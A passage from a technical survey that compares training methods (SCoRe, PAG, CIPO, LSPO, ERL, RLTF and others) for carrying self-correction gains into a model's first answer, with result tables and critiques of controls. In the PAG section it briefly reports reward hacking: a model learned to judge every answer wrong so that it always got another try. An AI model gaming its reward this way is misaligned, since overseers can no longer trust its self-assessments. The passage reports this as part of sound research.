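In the SCoRe experiments, models that stopped revising did not give better first answers. The version trained without fresh first attempts had nearly stopped, with revision adding only 0.2 points, yet its first answer scored 60.4%, below the control's 61.8%. Pair-SFT with right-to-right pairs had stopped completely, and its first answer scored 55.0%. A second call was useless to these models because they no longer revised, even though their first answers still had errors to fix.

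Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) made the same comparison with three open models in *PAG*. They trained each model with ordinary reinforcement learning on a single attempt, with plain two-attempt training, with their own version of SCoRe, and with their new method, PAG. Each cell in the table gives accuracy on the first attempt and then after revision. They tested the first two models on MATH-500 and the third on four maths tests, for which the table shows the average.

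| Accuracy (%), first → revised | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 53.2 → 52.4 | 28.7 → 26.6 | 32.7 → 32.8 |
| Single attempt (control) | 61.6 → 62.4 | 32.4 → 32.4 | 34.7 → 35.5 |
| Plain two-attempt | 62.1 → 64.0 | 33.3 → 35.4 | 35.8 → 36.9 |
| SCoRe | 61.9 → 63.9 | 32.0 → 35.2 | 34.8 → 37.4 |
| PAG | 62.2 → 65.2 | 35.1 → 36.7 | 36.3 → 38.3 |

SCoRe's first answers stay within 0.4 points of the control for every model, which agrees with the DeepMind team's own comparison. Unlike SCoRe, plain two-attempt training collapses. Jiang and colleagues found that, for the 1.5B model, the share of second answers that differed from the first fell steeply during training. Even so, the first answers from plain two-attempt training beat the control by 0.5, 0.9 and 1.1 points.

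So collapse does not seem to hurt the first answer, and two-attempt training may help it slightly. Even that small gain is hard to attribute to revision, because the researchers gave every method the same training settings but not the same amount of computing. Two-attempt training generates and uses more answers to each question. A control with twice as many single attempts could well have shown the same gain.

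Collapse is a problem when a person is in the conversation, because a user who points out a mistake would get the same wrong answer back. In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked at questions that a model failed five times in a row. After ordinary single-attempt reinforcement learning, the model gave the identical wrong answer all five times in about 70% of these cases, even though it was prompted to try again after each answer.

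### Rewarding late success

SCoRe rewards a correct first attempt. Other multi-turn training rewards only a correct final answer, which can make the first answer worse. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K with GRPO. When an answer was wrong, they used a fixed message to tell the model so and ask it to reflect and try again. This is external feedback because the message depends on the answer key.

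They compared ordinary single-turn training with three kinds of multi-turn training:

- A correct final answer earns a reward of 1, and the update reinforces every response in the conversation, including the wrong ones.
- A correct final answer earns 1, but the update applies only to the last response.
- The update applies to every response, and the reward shrinks with the number of turns t, as 1/log₂(t + 1). Success on the first turn earns 1, on the second 0.63 and on the third 0.5.

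With eight turns and feedback, all the models did about equally well. Without feedback, the multi-turn models did worse than the single-turn one, though the gap was smaller with the shrinking reward. The first scheme gives a model that fails twice and then succeeds the same reward as one that succeeds at once, and the training makes its two wrong answers more probable. This flaw can't fully explain the weaker results, because the second scheme leaves the wrong answers out of the update and did even worse.

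Liu, Song and colleagues measured single-turn ability with Pass@8, which counts a question as solved if any of eight independent answers is right. A model could lose accuracy on single answers and keep its Pass@8, or the other way round. They also report a sampling temperature of 0, at which a model always picks its most probable token, so the eight answers would be almost identical and Pass@8 would be close to ordinary accuracy. Their averages cover every step of training, so a model that merely learned more slowly would look worse. The result is therefore more useful as a warning about how to set the reward than as an estimate of how much single-turn ability a model would lose.

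It also contradicts Liu, Wang and colleagues less than it first appears to. They trained a Qwen2.5 model of the same size to respond to "try again" and reported that single-turn performance held up while multi-turn accuracy rose by up to 14%. Their reward, too, shrinks with each extra turn, which favors correct first answers. The dispute is mostly over the multi-turn gain. They gave their own model up to five tries with feedback and the single-turn model five independent tries, so only their own model could rule out answers it had already got wrong.

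### Two methods that improve the first answer

PAG, the last row in the table from Jiang and colleagues, adds a check between attempts. The model judges whether its answer is right and revises it only if it judged it wrong. Training rewards right answers and right judgements separately, and includes a progress bonus like SCoRe's. Separating the rewards mattered because when the researchers let the reward for a later answer count towards the judgement before it, the model learned to call every answer wrong, which always gave it another try.

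Improvement in the first answer accounts for 17% of the total gain over the single-attempt control for Qwen2.5-1.5B (0.6 of 3.6 points), 63% for Llama 3 8B (2.7 of 4.3) and 44% for Qwen2.5-7B (1.6 of 3.6). The remaining 3.0, 1.6 and 2.0 points come from revision. Llama's 2.7-point improvement is the best evidence here that learning to check and revise can help the first answer. The Qwen2.5-7B result is less reliable because four-fifths of the improvement comes from two AIME competitions with 30 problems each. On MATH-500, that model's first answer beat the control by only 0.8 points.

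Training with PAG improved the 7B model's checking far more than its answering. On MATH-500, the model recognised 14.3% of its wrong answers as wrong before this training and 76.4% after it. If a model that learns to spot its mistakes could easily learn to avoid them too, its first answers should have improved more than they did.

CIPO is the method most clearly aimed at improving a single pass. In *Learning from Failures*, Ren, Lou and colleagues (2026) combined ordinary GRPO with correction exercises, in which the model was given its own earlier responses and wrote new solutions. Both update the same weights. Plain GRPO gives a reward of 0 to a solution with one slip in the last line, the same as it gives to nonsense. In a correction exercise, the nearly correct solution is more likely to lead to a right answer, so the training can use what was good in it.

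The scores below are for single passes, with Qwen3-4B on six maths tests and Seed-Coder-8B on two code tests.

| Training | Maths average (%) | Code average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.82 | 46.64 |
| GRPO | 59.83 | 52.84 |
| GRPO, twice the questions per step | 59.66 | 52.63 |
| GRPO, twice the responses per question | 61.10 | 50.05 |
| PRIME | 62.88 | 48.04 |
| CIPO | 64.38 | 54.27 |

CIPO generates twice as many responses per step as standard GRPO, so the two doubled runs are the proper controls. Including them makes this comparison better than those for PAG. CIPO beats the stronger of the two by 3.3 points in maths and 1.6 in code. It also beats PRIME, which adds rewards for individual steps and does not train on corrections, by 1.5 points in maths.

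The lead also depends on more than correction. Ren and colleagues penalise the model for turning a right answer into a wrong one, adjust the mix of right and wrong responses it sees, and favour questions of medium difficulty. Without the penalty, the maths average fell to 57.41%, lower than any of the GRPO runs. Removing either of the other two parts, or using only old responses from the start of training, left it between 60% and 61%, slightly below the best GRPO run. Correction practice on its own therefore does not beat plain practice. Favouring medium-difficulty questions might have helped GRPO too, but the controls did not include it.

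The model also got better at correcting answers. Its score on the maths part of CriticBench, which tests critique and correction, rose from 67.64% to 75.38%, compared with 70.71% for GRPO. The main results show a better single pass, but they don't include a refinement loop on the model's own answers. They therefore give S and C but not R, and we can't tell from them how much a loop would still add.

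### What a loop adds after training

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* also tests whether revision beats sampling more answers. It compares 2K independent solutions with K solutions that the model revised once each, taking the most common answer in both cases. With 32 solutions per question, independent sampling added 7.4 points and sampling with revision added 10.5. Jiang and colleagues report a larger advantage for PAG on the 1.5B model, where eight solutions with one round of correction beat a vote over 64 independent ones. They estimate a fourfold saving.

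No untrained loop significantly beat voting at equal compute in Mirzaei's tests, so training seems to have made the difference. But the SCoRe and PAG comparisons count solutions instead of tokens, which leaves out the tokens each revision uses to read the draft and those PAG uses to write a judgement. A fairer baseline would be a vote over samples from the single-attempt control, which in SCoRe's case starts 1.8 points higher.

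The source of the corrections matters too. When RISE used a stronger model's answers, voting over five successive turns scored 55.0% on GSM8K, against 51.0% for five independent samples from the same trained model. When Llama 3 8B learned from its own samples, successive turns scored lower than independent samples, at 73.8% against 80.7%.

In *SRPO*, Liu and colleagues make the bolder claim that their training increases the benefit of each further round of refinement. On the 2024 AIME, a round added an average of 1.8 points for their model, 1.2 for the GRPO model and 0.9 for the starting model. If this is right, training on reflections would both improve the single pass and make the refinement loop more useful.

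The evidence is too weak to rely on. The test has only 30 problems, so the 0.6-point advantage over GRPO is less than a fifth of a problem per round, and less than one problem over the five rounds tested. No margin of error is reported for these gains, while the single-pass scores have standard deviations of 1.4 and 1.7 points over five runs. The description of the set-up omits what feedback, if any, the model received between rounds. The starting model's score on this test is also uncertain, because it is 60.0% in one table and 45.0% in another.

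Their explanation is also doubtful. They attribute the larger gains to training the model to benefit from reflections, but in self-distillation only the teacher receives the reflection, and the student learns to do without it.

In the same work, SCoRe reached 77.9% on MATH-500 and GRPO reached 72.2% from the same starting model. The table does not show which of SCoRe's two attempts was scored. Elsewhere, Liu and colleagues describe SCoRe as doubling the compute used at inference, which suggests that the score is for the second attempt. The gap may therefore not mean that SCoRe gives better first answers.

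## Fine-tuning on the revised answer alone

The DeepMind team compared SCoRe with fine-tuning runs in which the model practised writing a correction after a wrong draft. The simplest way to move a refinement loop's work into a single pass is to leave the draft out of the training data. Developers run the loop in advance on a large set of questions and keep the good revisions, without the drafts and critiques. They then fine-tune the model to write each revision straight from its question. For the dachshund problem, the training example contains only the question and the corrected program.

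### The loss and what selection does to it

The standard fine-tuning loss, as *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) gives it, needs only the question x and the chosen response y*:

L(θ) = average over all pairs (x, y*) of −log p_θ(y* | x)

Here θ stands for the model's weights. If the model gives the corrected program a probability of 10%, the loss on that example is about 2.3 (using natural logarithms). The loss falls to about 0.7 at 50% and to zero at 100%.

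The loss is lowest when the model gives each response the probability it has among the training examples. If the developers keep every revision, a model that minimizes the loss will therefore give right and wrong answers as often as the loop does. If the loop solves a question 60% of the time, the model would solve it 60% of the time in a single pass.

Selection changes what the model is copying. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) treats it as weighting each response by its reward. Let μ(y | x) be the probability that the loop returns y, with r(y) again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The new target is

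μ*(y | x) = μ(y | x) r(y) / Σ μ(y′ | x) r(y′)

where the sum runs over all possible responses y′. The wrong answers drop out and the right ones scale up to fill the gap, so the question with a 60% success rate now has only right examples. In principle, a model can learn to do better than the loop that taught it. The rejected answers have no influence at all, whereas GRPO would actively make them less probable. Ignoring them keeps the training stable but throws some information away.

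Selection can produce useful training examples even when revision lowers accuracy overall. The earlier model gets 90% of its drafts right, then fixes a quarter of the wrong ones and breaks 5% of the right ones, so revision lowers its accuracy to 88%. But a checker that can choose between the draft and the revision will find a right answer to 92.5% of the questions. Without a checker, developers would be training on answers slightly worse than the drafts. Revision could easily have this effect, since most models tested on *RefineBench* (2025) scored the same or up to 2.5 points lower after revising without guidance.

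In that example, though, 90 of the 92.5 right answers were already in the drafts, and only the other 2.5 came from revision. The proper control is therefore a model fine-tuned on its own selected first attempts, ideally with as many attempts per question as the loop makes calls.

Selection also favors easy questions in the training data. Ten runs of the loop produce, on average, nine examples for a question it solves 90% of the time and one for a question it solves 10% of the time. Questions the loop never solves produce none, although the model may need the most help with them.

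### Constitutional AI's revision stage

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) was an early large-scale use of this method and had no selection step. The researchers wanted to make Anthropic's models less harmful without asking people to label harmful answers. They took a model they had trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour. In their example, a user asks for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. They then ask the model to identify what is harmful in its answer, and it writes that breaking in would invade the neighbour's privacy. When they ask it to rewrite the answer, it advises the user against breaking in.

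They repeated this four times for each of 182,831 prompts, each time drawing one of 16 written principles at random, which produced about 731,000 revisions. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model with no assistant training on the revisions from all four rounds, mixing in ordinary helpful responses to keep the model useful.

A separate model trained on human preferences rated the revisions as more harmless after each round, which gave some reason to use them without filtering. It also rated them as less helpful. Deleting the critiques from the training examples probably did little harm, because the largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and asking large models for a revision without a critique worked almost as well.

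Crowdworkers compared the fine-tuned model's single answers with those of other models. They judged it more harmless than the kind of helpful-only model that had written the revisions, but less harmless than one trained on human labels for harm. They also judged it less helpful than either. The model had clearly learned something from the revisions. Extra training alone is unlikely to explain the improvement in harmlessness, because training on the unrevised drafts would have taught the model to recommend the app.

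It is harder to say how much of the benefit of revision carried over, because these results compare the trained model with other trained models, not with the loop's own revised answers. Bai and colleagues also saw this stage as preparation for reinforcement learning, which brought most of the improvement. They wanted to shift the model's answers enough that the later stage would need less exploration.

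### Distilling slower procedures

*Distilling System 2 into System 1* (2024) tested the recipe more broadly, on four procedures in which Llama-2-70B-chat writes intermediate text before its final answer. The paper calls any such procedure "System 2" and answering directly "System 1". The researchers ran the four procedures on questions without using the correct answers, kept the consistent outputs, and trained the model to give only the final answer.

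| Procedure and task | Untrained, direct (%) | With the procedure (%) | Trained, direct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase and Respond, last letters of words | 30.0 | 44.5 | 98.0 |
| Rephrase and Respond, coin flips | 56.1 | 77.2 | 75.7 |
| System 2 Attention, questions with a biased hint | 51.6 | 76.0 | 81.3 |
| Branch-Solve-Merge, judging two responses | 32.0 | 49.1 | 58.4 |
| Chain-of-thought, grade-school maths | 7.6 | 52.8 | 7.1 |

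The figures are accuracies, except in the fourth row, which gives agreement with human judges.

In Rephrase and Respond, the model restates the question before answering it. The first task was to join the last letters of given words, so that "Edgar Bob" becomes "rb". The trained model scored more than twice as high as the procedure that generated its training data. Some of the difference came from running the procedure eight times per question and keeping the majority answer. Without that filter, the trained model scored 87.5%.

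A control trained on the model's own direct answers, without rephrasing but filtered in the same way, scored 69.5%, up from 30.0%. So more than half of the 68-point gain needed no rephrasing. The model may mostly have been learning what form the answer should take, which would also explain why three training steps were enough.

The coin-flip task gives a cleaner test. The model reads who did and didn't flip a coin and has to decide whether it is still heads up. The control scored 54.5%, slightly below the untrained model, while the model trained on the procedure's answers scored 75.7%, close to the procedure's 77.2%. If the old procedure's score stands in for R, the share carried over is (75.7 − 54.5) / (77.2 − 54.5), or 93%. Part of the benefit was also available without training. Adding "Flip means reverse" and a request for a yes or no to the prompt raised the untrained model's direct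 score to 66.8%, which closed about half the gap to the procedure.

System 2 Attention is closer to a refinement loop, but the model revises the question instead of the answer, removing biased or irrelevant material before answering. After training, the model ignored the bias without rewriting the question. It outperformed the original procedure and used an average of 56 tokens instead of 147. Selection helped again, though by less, as the score without it was 78.6%.

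In Branch-Solve-Merge, the model compares two chatbot responses by listing criteria, scoring the responses on each one and combining the scores. This took about 2,100 tokens, while the trained model gave its verdict in four tokens. Models that act as judges often favour whichever response comes first, so the researchers trained the model only on verdicts that stayed the same when they swapped the order. The trained model learned to be more consistent than the original procedure, changing its verdict after a swap in 12.2% of cases rather than 30.4%.

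Fine-tuning on the answer alone failed completely on maths. Llama got 52.8% of GSM8K right with chain-of-thought, where the model works through a problem step by step. The researchers took the majority answer from ten such attempts at each training question, deleted the working, and fine-tuned the model on 7,461 questions paired with bare answers. It then scored 7.1%, no better than it had before fine-tuning when answering directly with eight examples in its prompt. Only 56.8% of the training answers were correct, but that can't be the main reason for the failure, because a model that had learned to answer as well as the procedure would still have got about half the questions right.

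This experiment defined one pass in the strictest way, as an answer with no written reasoning. The trained model had about 18 tokens to do what had previously taken 270. Someone replacing a refinement loop could instead train on examples that leave out the faulty draft and the critique but keep the working in the revised solution. The model would still answer in a single pass.

### Lifted State Policy Optimization

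The most direct recent test keeps the working. Zhuang, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Lifted State Policy Optimization*, known as LSPO, run the revision process during training and discard it at deployment. The process starts from the model's direct answer to a training question. At each step, the model chooses one of three actions:

- Revise rewrites a limited part of the current answer, such as an equation or a few lines of code.
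- Switch replaces the current answer with another one sampled for the same question.
- Stop ends the process.

The model makes at most six moves, which gives up to seven candidates, including the original answer. A small learned network then gives each candidate a score called its energy, where lower is better. Zhuang and colleagues train this network on pairs of answers to the same question, using checkers such as software tests to decide which answer should have the lower energy, and freeze it before the main training begins.

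Each answer is also paired with eight learned numbers that summarize the revisions so far. The energy network and the part of the model that chooses actions both take these numbers as input. The "lifting" in the method's name refers to adding them to the text, and the method scores 0.9 points lower without it.

A revise or switch move earns the fall in energy minus two costs:

reward = old energy − new energy − 0.10 × d − 0.01

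The quantity d measures how much of the text has changed, from 0 to 1. If a revision changes a fifth of an answer and lowers its energy from 0.60 to 0.35, its reward is 0.25 − 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.22. If another revision of the same size would lower the energy only to 0.34, its reward would be −0.02. Stopping has a reward of 0, so the model should stop. The two subtracted penalties are meant to discourage the sweeping rewrites that tend to break answers.

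So far this resembles the methods that train a model to revise. What is different is the next step, in which the candidate with the lowest energy, x*, becomes a fine-tuning example for the original question q. Zhuang and colleagues call the resulting term the internalisation loss:

L_SI = −average of log p_θ(x* | q)

This is the ordinary fine-tuning loss from the start of the section. The full training objective adds 0.3 times this loss to the reinforcement learning loss for the actions. Both losses update the same model, and the training is on-policy. After training, the energy network and the three actions are no longer needed.

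### Accuracy on Qwen3.5-27B

Zhuang and colleagues trained on 92,000 maths, code, science and logic questions. The table shows the combined accuracy of the open model Qwen3.5-27B on six tests: MATH-500 and the 2025 AIME for maths, LiveCodeBench for programming, ZebraLogic for logic puzzles, GPQA for science, and MMLU-Pro for general knowledge.

| Method | Calls at inference | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
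| Untrained | Single pass | 65.9 |
| GRPO | Single pass | 70.0 |
| Select, then fine-tune | Single pass | 70.6 |
| LSPO | Single pass | 71.8 |
| Reflection | Critique and revision | 71.9 |

Over three training runs, the standard deviations were 0.17 for selecting and fine-tuning, 0.15 for LSPO and 0.19 for reflection.

LSPO gained 5.9 points over the untrained model, but GRPO gained 4.1 points without any revisions. Ordinary practice with a checker can therefore produce roughly 70% of the improvement, and LSPO's additions account for at most 1.8 points. The comparison slightly favours LSPO, which used about a quarter more training compute than GRPO. LSPO also led GRPO by 1.8 points on a small Gemma model, 1.1 on a larger Qwen model and 1.0 on five tests that Zhuang and colleagues had kept out of training and selection.

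The simple recipe of selecting revisions and then fine-tuning on them scored 70.6%, beating GRPO by 0.6 points. Its candidates came from a full LSPO run, and a checker picked the best of them. A developer starting from scratch would have only the untrained model's revisions, so the 70.6% probably overstates how well the recipe would work for them. Selecting with the energy score instead of the checker gave 70.8%, a difference too small to show which selector is better.

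That is surprising, because the energy score isn't very good at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each for the same question, it ranks the right one higher 73% of the time on the kinds of task used to train it and 66% of the time on others. Perhaps the LSPO run had already produced such good candidates that the choice among them mattered little.

Removing the internalisation loss from LSPO lowered its accuracy to 70.3%, barely above GRPO. The model still learned to revise, but this hardly improved its direct answers, even though it used the same weights for both. Revision training in SCoRe also did little for the first answer.

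### Does LSPO match reflection?

Zhuang and colleagues conclude that LSPO matches reflection in a single pass, with 28% less waiting time and 26% fewer tokens. For average accuracy, the claim that they match is fair within limits. If the runs are treated as independent, the standard deviations give a 95% interval for the difference from about 0.5 points in reflection's favour to 0.3 in LSPO's. That is close enough if half a point doesn't matter, but half a point is more than a quarter of LSPO's lead over GRPO. The interval is also rough, because it is based on three runs and leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of test questions. Zhuang and colleagues give intervals for LSPO's lead over the other methods, but not for this comparison.

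The bigger problem is that they don't make clear which model was doing the reflecting. Their specification of the rival methods covers the candidates, selectors and rewards in detail, but has no entry for reflection. The match means something different in each case:

| Model that reflects | Gain from reflection (points) | Meaning of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 6.0 | LSPO replaces the old loop, but a new loop might add more |
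| GRPO-trained | 1.9 | LSPO replaces a loop on top of ordinary training |
| LSPO-trained | 0.1 | A loop adds almost nothing after training |

Only the last case would give a value for R. The share carried over would then be 1.8/1.9, or 95%, with a remaining gain of 0.1 points. The standard deviation is weak evidence that the reflecting model was trained. Zhuang and colleagues calculate it across training runs and give none for the untrained model's 65.9%, but they do give one for the untrained model on the five extra tests. A 6-point gain from one round of unguided reflection would also be unusually large, but that isn't conclusive either.

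The reflection loop was short, whichever model ran it. It produced about 1,705 tokens per question, compared with 1,370 for a single answer from the GRPO model. A full draft, a critique and a second solution would normally take at least twice as many tokens as one answer, so either the drafts were short or the revisions changed only small parts of them. A more thorough loop might have scored higher than 71.9%.

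Other measurements suggest that revision may still be useful after training. Zhuang and colleagues compared answers before and after the model revised them and found that LSPO fixed 6.4% of all answers and broke 1.7%, a net gain of 4.7 points. They discuss this as revision at test time, but the description of the measurement doesn't say where the starting answers came from. If those were the trained model's direct answers, revision still adds several points after training. Because of this possibility, the 71.8% and 71.9% don't prove that reflection has become useless.

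On MATH-500, however, revision broke more answers than it fixed, both for LSPO and for the other methods. Zhuang and colleagues attribute this to the structure of algebraic solutions, in which changing one step without changing the steps before it makes the solution inconsistent. LSPO's direct answers on MATH-500 still improved. This is possible because LSPO always includes the original answer among the candidates it selects from, so the model can learn from that answer when the revisions are worse. The improvement on this test may therefore come more from training on good first attempts than from training on corrections.

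They also tried drawing extra candidates from one trained model and choosing the one with the lowest energy. On the 500 MATH-500 questions, drawing two extra candidates raised the number of correct answers by three. Drawing sixteen lowered it by two, although the average energy of the chosen answers kept falling. With that many candidates, the search had begun to find wrong answers to which the energy network gave low energy. This experiment is a poor substitute for a test of reflection because it involved no critique, but it shows that choosing the lowest-energy candidate can't simply replace the refinement loop at inference.

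Equal average scores can also hide differences on individual questions. On one AIME problem that required a search through many cases, reflection replaced the first derivation with a new one. LSPO corrected a small algebraic error but stayed on the wrong branch. Zhuang and colleagues say LSPO's main weakness is that it learns repairs close to the original answer, while some problems need a different plan. A developer who replaced reflection with LSPO might see the same average score but no longer solve some problems that require a fresh start.

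## Reinforcement learning that teaches the first attempt from the second

In LSPO, the model has to revise its answers without any explanation of what is wrong with them. Two methods from February 2026 use outside feedback during training to supply one. In one method the feedback is the messages from a game, and in the other it is critiques from a much larger model. Neither method needs this feedback at deployment. Both repeat four steps:

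1. The model answers a question x with a first attempt, y₁.
2. A source outside the model returns feedback on that attempt.
3. The model uses the feedback to write a second attempt, y₂.
4. If y₂ is good, an update raises its probability given the question alone, p_θ(y₂ | x).

On the dachshund problem, the feedback might be that the answer is in minutes. The model then writes the program that divides by 60, and the update makes that program more probable as a reply to the question alone. SCoRe would instead raise p_θ(y₂ | x, y₁), the probability of the corrected program with the faulty one still in the prompt. The model writes new second attempts at every training step, so it trains on corrections of its current mistakes.

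### Games without the rules

*Experiential Reinforcement Learning*, or ERL, applies this design to two games and a question-answering task. In FrozenLake, the model has eight moves to steer an agent across a grid to a goal. It sees the grid as letters, such as C for a hole, and must work out what they mean from messages such as "The agent fell into the hole". The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. In Sokoban, the model has eight moves to push a box onto a target, again without knowing the rules. HotpotQA questions need facts from several Wikipedia articles, which the model finds with a search tool, and answers can earn partial credit. The model alternates between acting and observing in these tasks, so a single pass here means one attempt at the whole task, which may take several calls.

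If the first attempt earns less than the full reward, the model writes a reflection on what to change. It bases this on the task, the attempt, the messages and the reward, plus a memory of earlier reflections that led to success. For the second attempt, it sees only the task and the reflection. GRPO then updates the model on both attempts and on the reflection, which earns the reward of the second attempt. A further loss does the transfer:

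L = −average of 1[r(y₂) > 0] × log p_θ(y₂ | x)

The factor 1[r(y₂) > 0] is 1 if the second attempt earned any reward and 0 otherwise, so the loss is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on successful retries, with the reflection removed from the prompt.

At first, the researchers also had the model reflect on its successful attempts. Some of those reflections contained shortcuts that worked only on the current puzzle, and training became unstable.

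Reflections and retries take extra computing, so the researchers gave ERL fewer first attempts at each task than plain GRPO, which made ten. ERL made five according to the main text and four according to the appendix, with at most one reflection and one retry for each. With four first attempts, ERL produces at most twelve generations per task to GRPO's ten, and fewer as the model improves and needs fewer retries. The control is therefore reasonably well matched. The table shows the average reward on new tasks, without reflection or feedback on an earlier attempt.

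| Average reward | GRPO | ERL | ERL without memory | ERL without reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, FrozenLake | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Olmo-3-7B, FrozenLake | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Olmo-3-7B, Sokoban | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Olmo-3-7B, HotpotQA | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

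ERL beats GRPO in all six rows. The abstract's "+81%" is the rise on Sokoban from 0.06 to 0.87, or 81 percentage points. GRPO has particular trouble with tasks like Sokoban because it gets no training signal from a group of attempts that all fail. If a model solves 1% of the puzzles, all ten attempts at a puzzle fail about 90% of the time. Retries with feedback produce more successes to learn from. ERL's lead is much smaller on HotpotQA, where GRPO can already use partial credit to rank attempts.

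The version without reflection still gives the model a second attempt, but shows it only the raw record of the first and a general instruction to do better. On Sokoban, this raised Qwen's score from 0.06 to 0.59, about two-thirds of ERL's gain. On FrozenLake, it scored 0.60, far below plain GRPO, so retries without a diagnosis can be a worse use of compute than ordinary training.

Removing the memory made a clear difference only for Qwen on FrozenLake. Olmo did slightly better on Sokoban without it. The researchers suspect that wrong reflections from early in training stayed in the memory and misled the model, but a difference of 0.04 on 100 test puzzles may also be due to chance.

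None of these versions removes only the transfer loss, and GRPO also trains the model on the second attempts, so the results don't show how much of the gain comes from training on y₂ without the reflection. They also don't show what share of the second attempt's improvement carries over to the first, because the scores after reflection appear only as curves for the training tasks. Those curves stay above the first-attempt curves throughout, so feedback was still helping late in training.

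### Why a reliable second attempt can teach nothing

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, start from the quantity they want to improve, which is the average reward of an answer to the question alone:

J_single = average of r(y), where the model writes y from x

Ordinary two-turn training instead maximises the average of r(y₁) + r(y₂), and a model can increase that sum just by getting better at using feedback. For their first method, RLTF-SD, they let the model write N first attempts at a question, collect a critique of each, and let the model write N second attempts. They then change the weights in the direction

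(1/N) × Σ Aᵢ ∇ log p_θ(y₂ⁱ | x)

Here ∇ log p_θ(y₂ⁱ | x) is the direction of change in the parameters θ that most quickly makes the i-th second attempt more probable as a reply to the question x alone. Aᵢ scales this change, and a negative Aᵢ makes the attempt less probable. A smaller part of the update applies ordinary reinforcement learning to both turns.

The usual choice for Aᵢ, as in GRPO, is the reward of the second attempt minus the average reward of all N second attempts. With this choice, the update does nothing when the feedback corrects every wrong attempt. If two of eight first attempts at the dachshund problem are right, and all eight second attempts are right after the critiques, the average is 1 and every Aᵢ is 1 − 1 = 0. The model learns nothing from the problem, although it still gets it wrong three times out of four without a critique.

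If each second attempt is right with probability p, all N have the same reward with probability

pᴺ + (1 − p)ᴺ

With N = 8, the group size in the experiments, that is 66% for p = 0.95 and 92% for p = 0.99, so most of the groups with good feedback would be wasted.

Song and colleagues subtract the average reward of the first attempts instead:

Aᵢ = r(y₂ⁱ) − average of r(y₁)

In the example, each correct second attempt gets 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. If one had been wrong, it would have got −0.25. The weights of correct second attempts shrink as the first attempts improve and reach zero only when all the first attempts are right. The team also considered comparing each second attempt only with its own first attempt. That comparison is noisier, and it gives no weight to a correct second attempt when the first was also right.

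Another difficulty is that the model wrote the second attempts with a critique in the prompt and might never have written them without one. An exact estimate of the gradient of J_single would correct for this by multiplying each term by p_θ(y₂ | x) / p_θ(y₂ | x, y₁, c), where c is the critique. This correction is useless in practice because a handful of responses would dominate the estimate. On AIME problems, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities averaged 142 per response, or a factor of more than 10⁶¹.

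Training was still unstable when they limited the ratio to a narrow range, so they removed the ratio. This left a weighted form of fine-tuning on second attempts. It no longer follows J_single exactly, but it did best in their tests on a logic puzzle and on maths. Subtracting the second-turn average did worse, and so did imitating only the correct second attempts, which is close to ERL's transfer loss.

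### Learning to predict the critique

The second method, RLTF-FM, leaves out the step that trains the model to write y₂ from x. It takes ordinary two-turn GRPO and adds a loss for predicting the critique:

L = −average of log p_θ(c | x, y₁)

Song and colleagues argue that training a model only to describe what is wrong with its answers also improves the answers, because the same weights do both jobs. If the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, GRPO needs roughly a thousand attempts to get one useful signal. But every failed attempt has a critique, and the model can learn from each word of it. They prove a version of this argument for a simplified model early in training, when its responses still come from the starting distribution.

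A model that can predict critiques can also write its own at inference. Song and colleagues let the trained model criticise and revise its answers for up to five rounds on the logic puzzle and on MATH500. Accuracy rose, then levelled off after a few rounds, so refinement still improved accuracy after training, even without outside feedback.

### First-attempt scores

In the main experiments, Llama-3.1-8B learned from critiques by Qwen3-235B, a model almost thirty times its size. The tasks included three kinds of generated puzzle. In Knights and Knaves, the model works out who is lying. In Binary Matrix, it finds each cell's distance to the nearest zero, and in Shortest Path, it finds a route through a grid. For maths, the team trained the model on problems from either DAPO or DeepMath and tested it on MATH500. LitBench tests story writing, and a language model scores the stories from 1 to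 10. Scores below are for first attempts and are in per cent, except for LitBench.

| First attempt | Untrained | GRPO, single-turn | GRPO, two-turn | RLTF-SD | RLTF-FM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500 (DAPO) | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
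| MATH500 (DeepMath) | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
| LitBench | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

Two-turn GRPO had the same critiques as the two new methods, but in most rows it did about as well on the first attempt as GRPO without them. The model did learn to use critiques, scoring 63.6% on Knights and Knaves and 83.6% on Shortest Path after reading one, but very little of that ability carried over to its first attempts. This agrees with the SCoRe results, where training the model to revise gave no better first answers than training it to answer.

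Binary Matrix is a large exception, at 95.0% against 12.5%. Song and colleagues don't explain it. The untrained model solves only one puzzle in a thousand, so whether GRPO improves the model may depend on a few early successes, and two attempts at each puzzle give it more chances to succeed.

### The share carried over

The experiments supply all three scores that the share carried over needs. Single-turn GRPO gives C, the trained model's first attempt gives S, and the same model's second attempt after a critique gives R. Song and colleagues report these scores without calculating the share. For RLTF-SD, putting them into the formula gives:

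Knights and Knaves: (80.2 − 37.3) / (89.6 − 37.3) = 42.9/52.3 = 82%

MATH500 (DAPO): (54.8 − 52.6) / (72.5 − 52.6) = 2.2/19.9 = 11%

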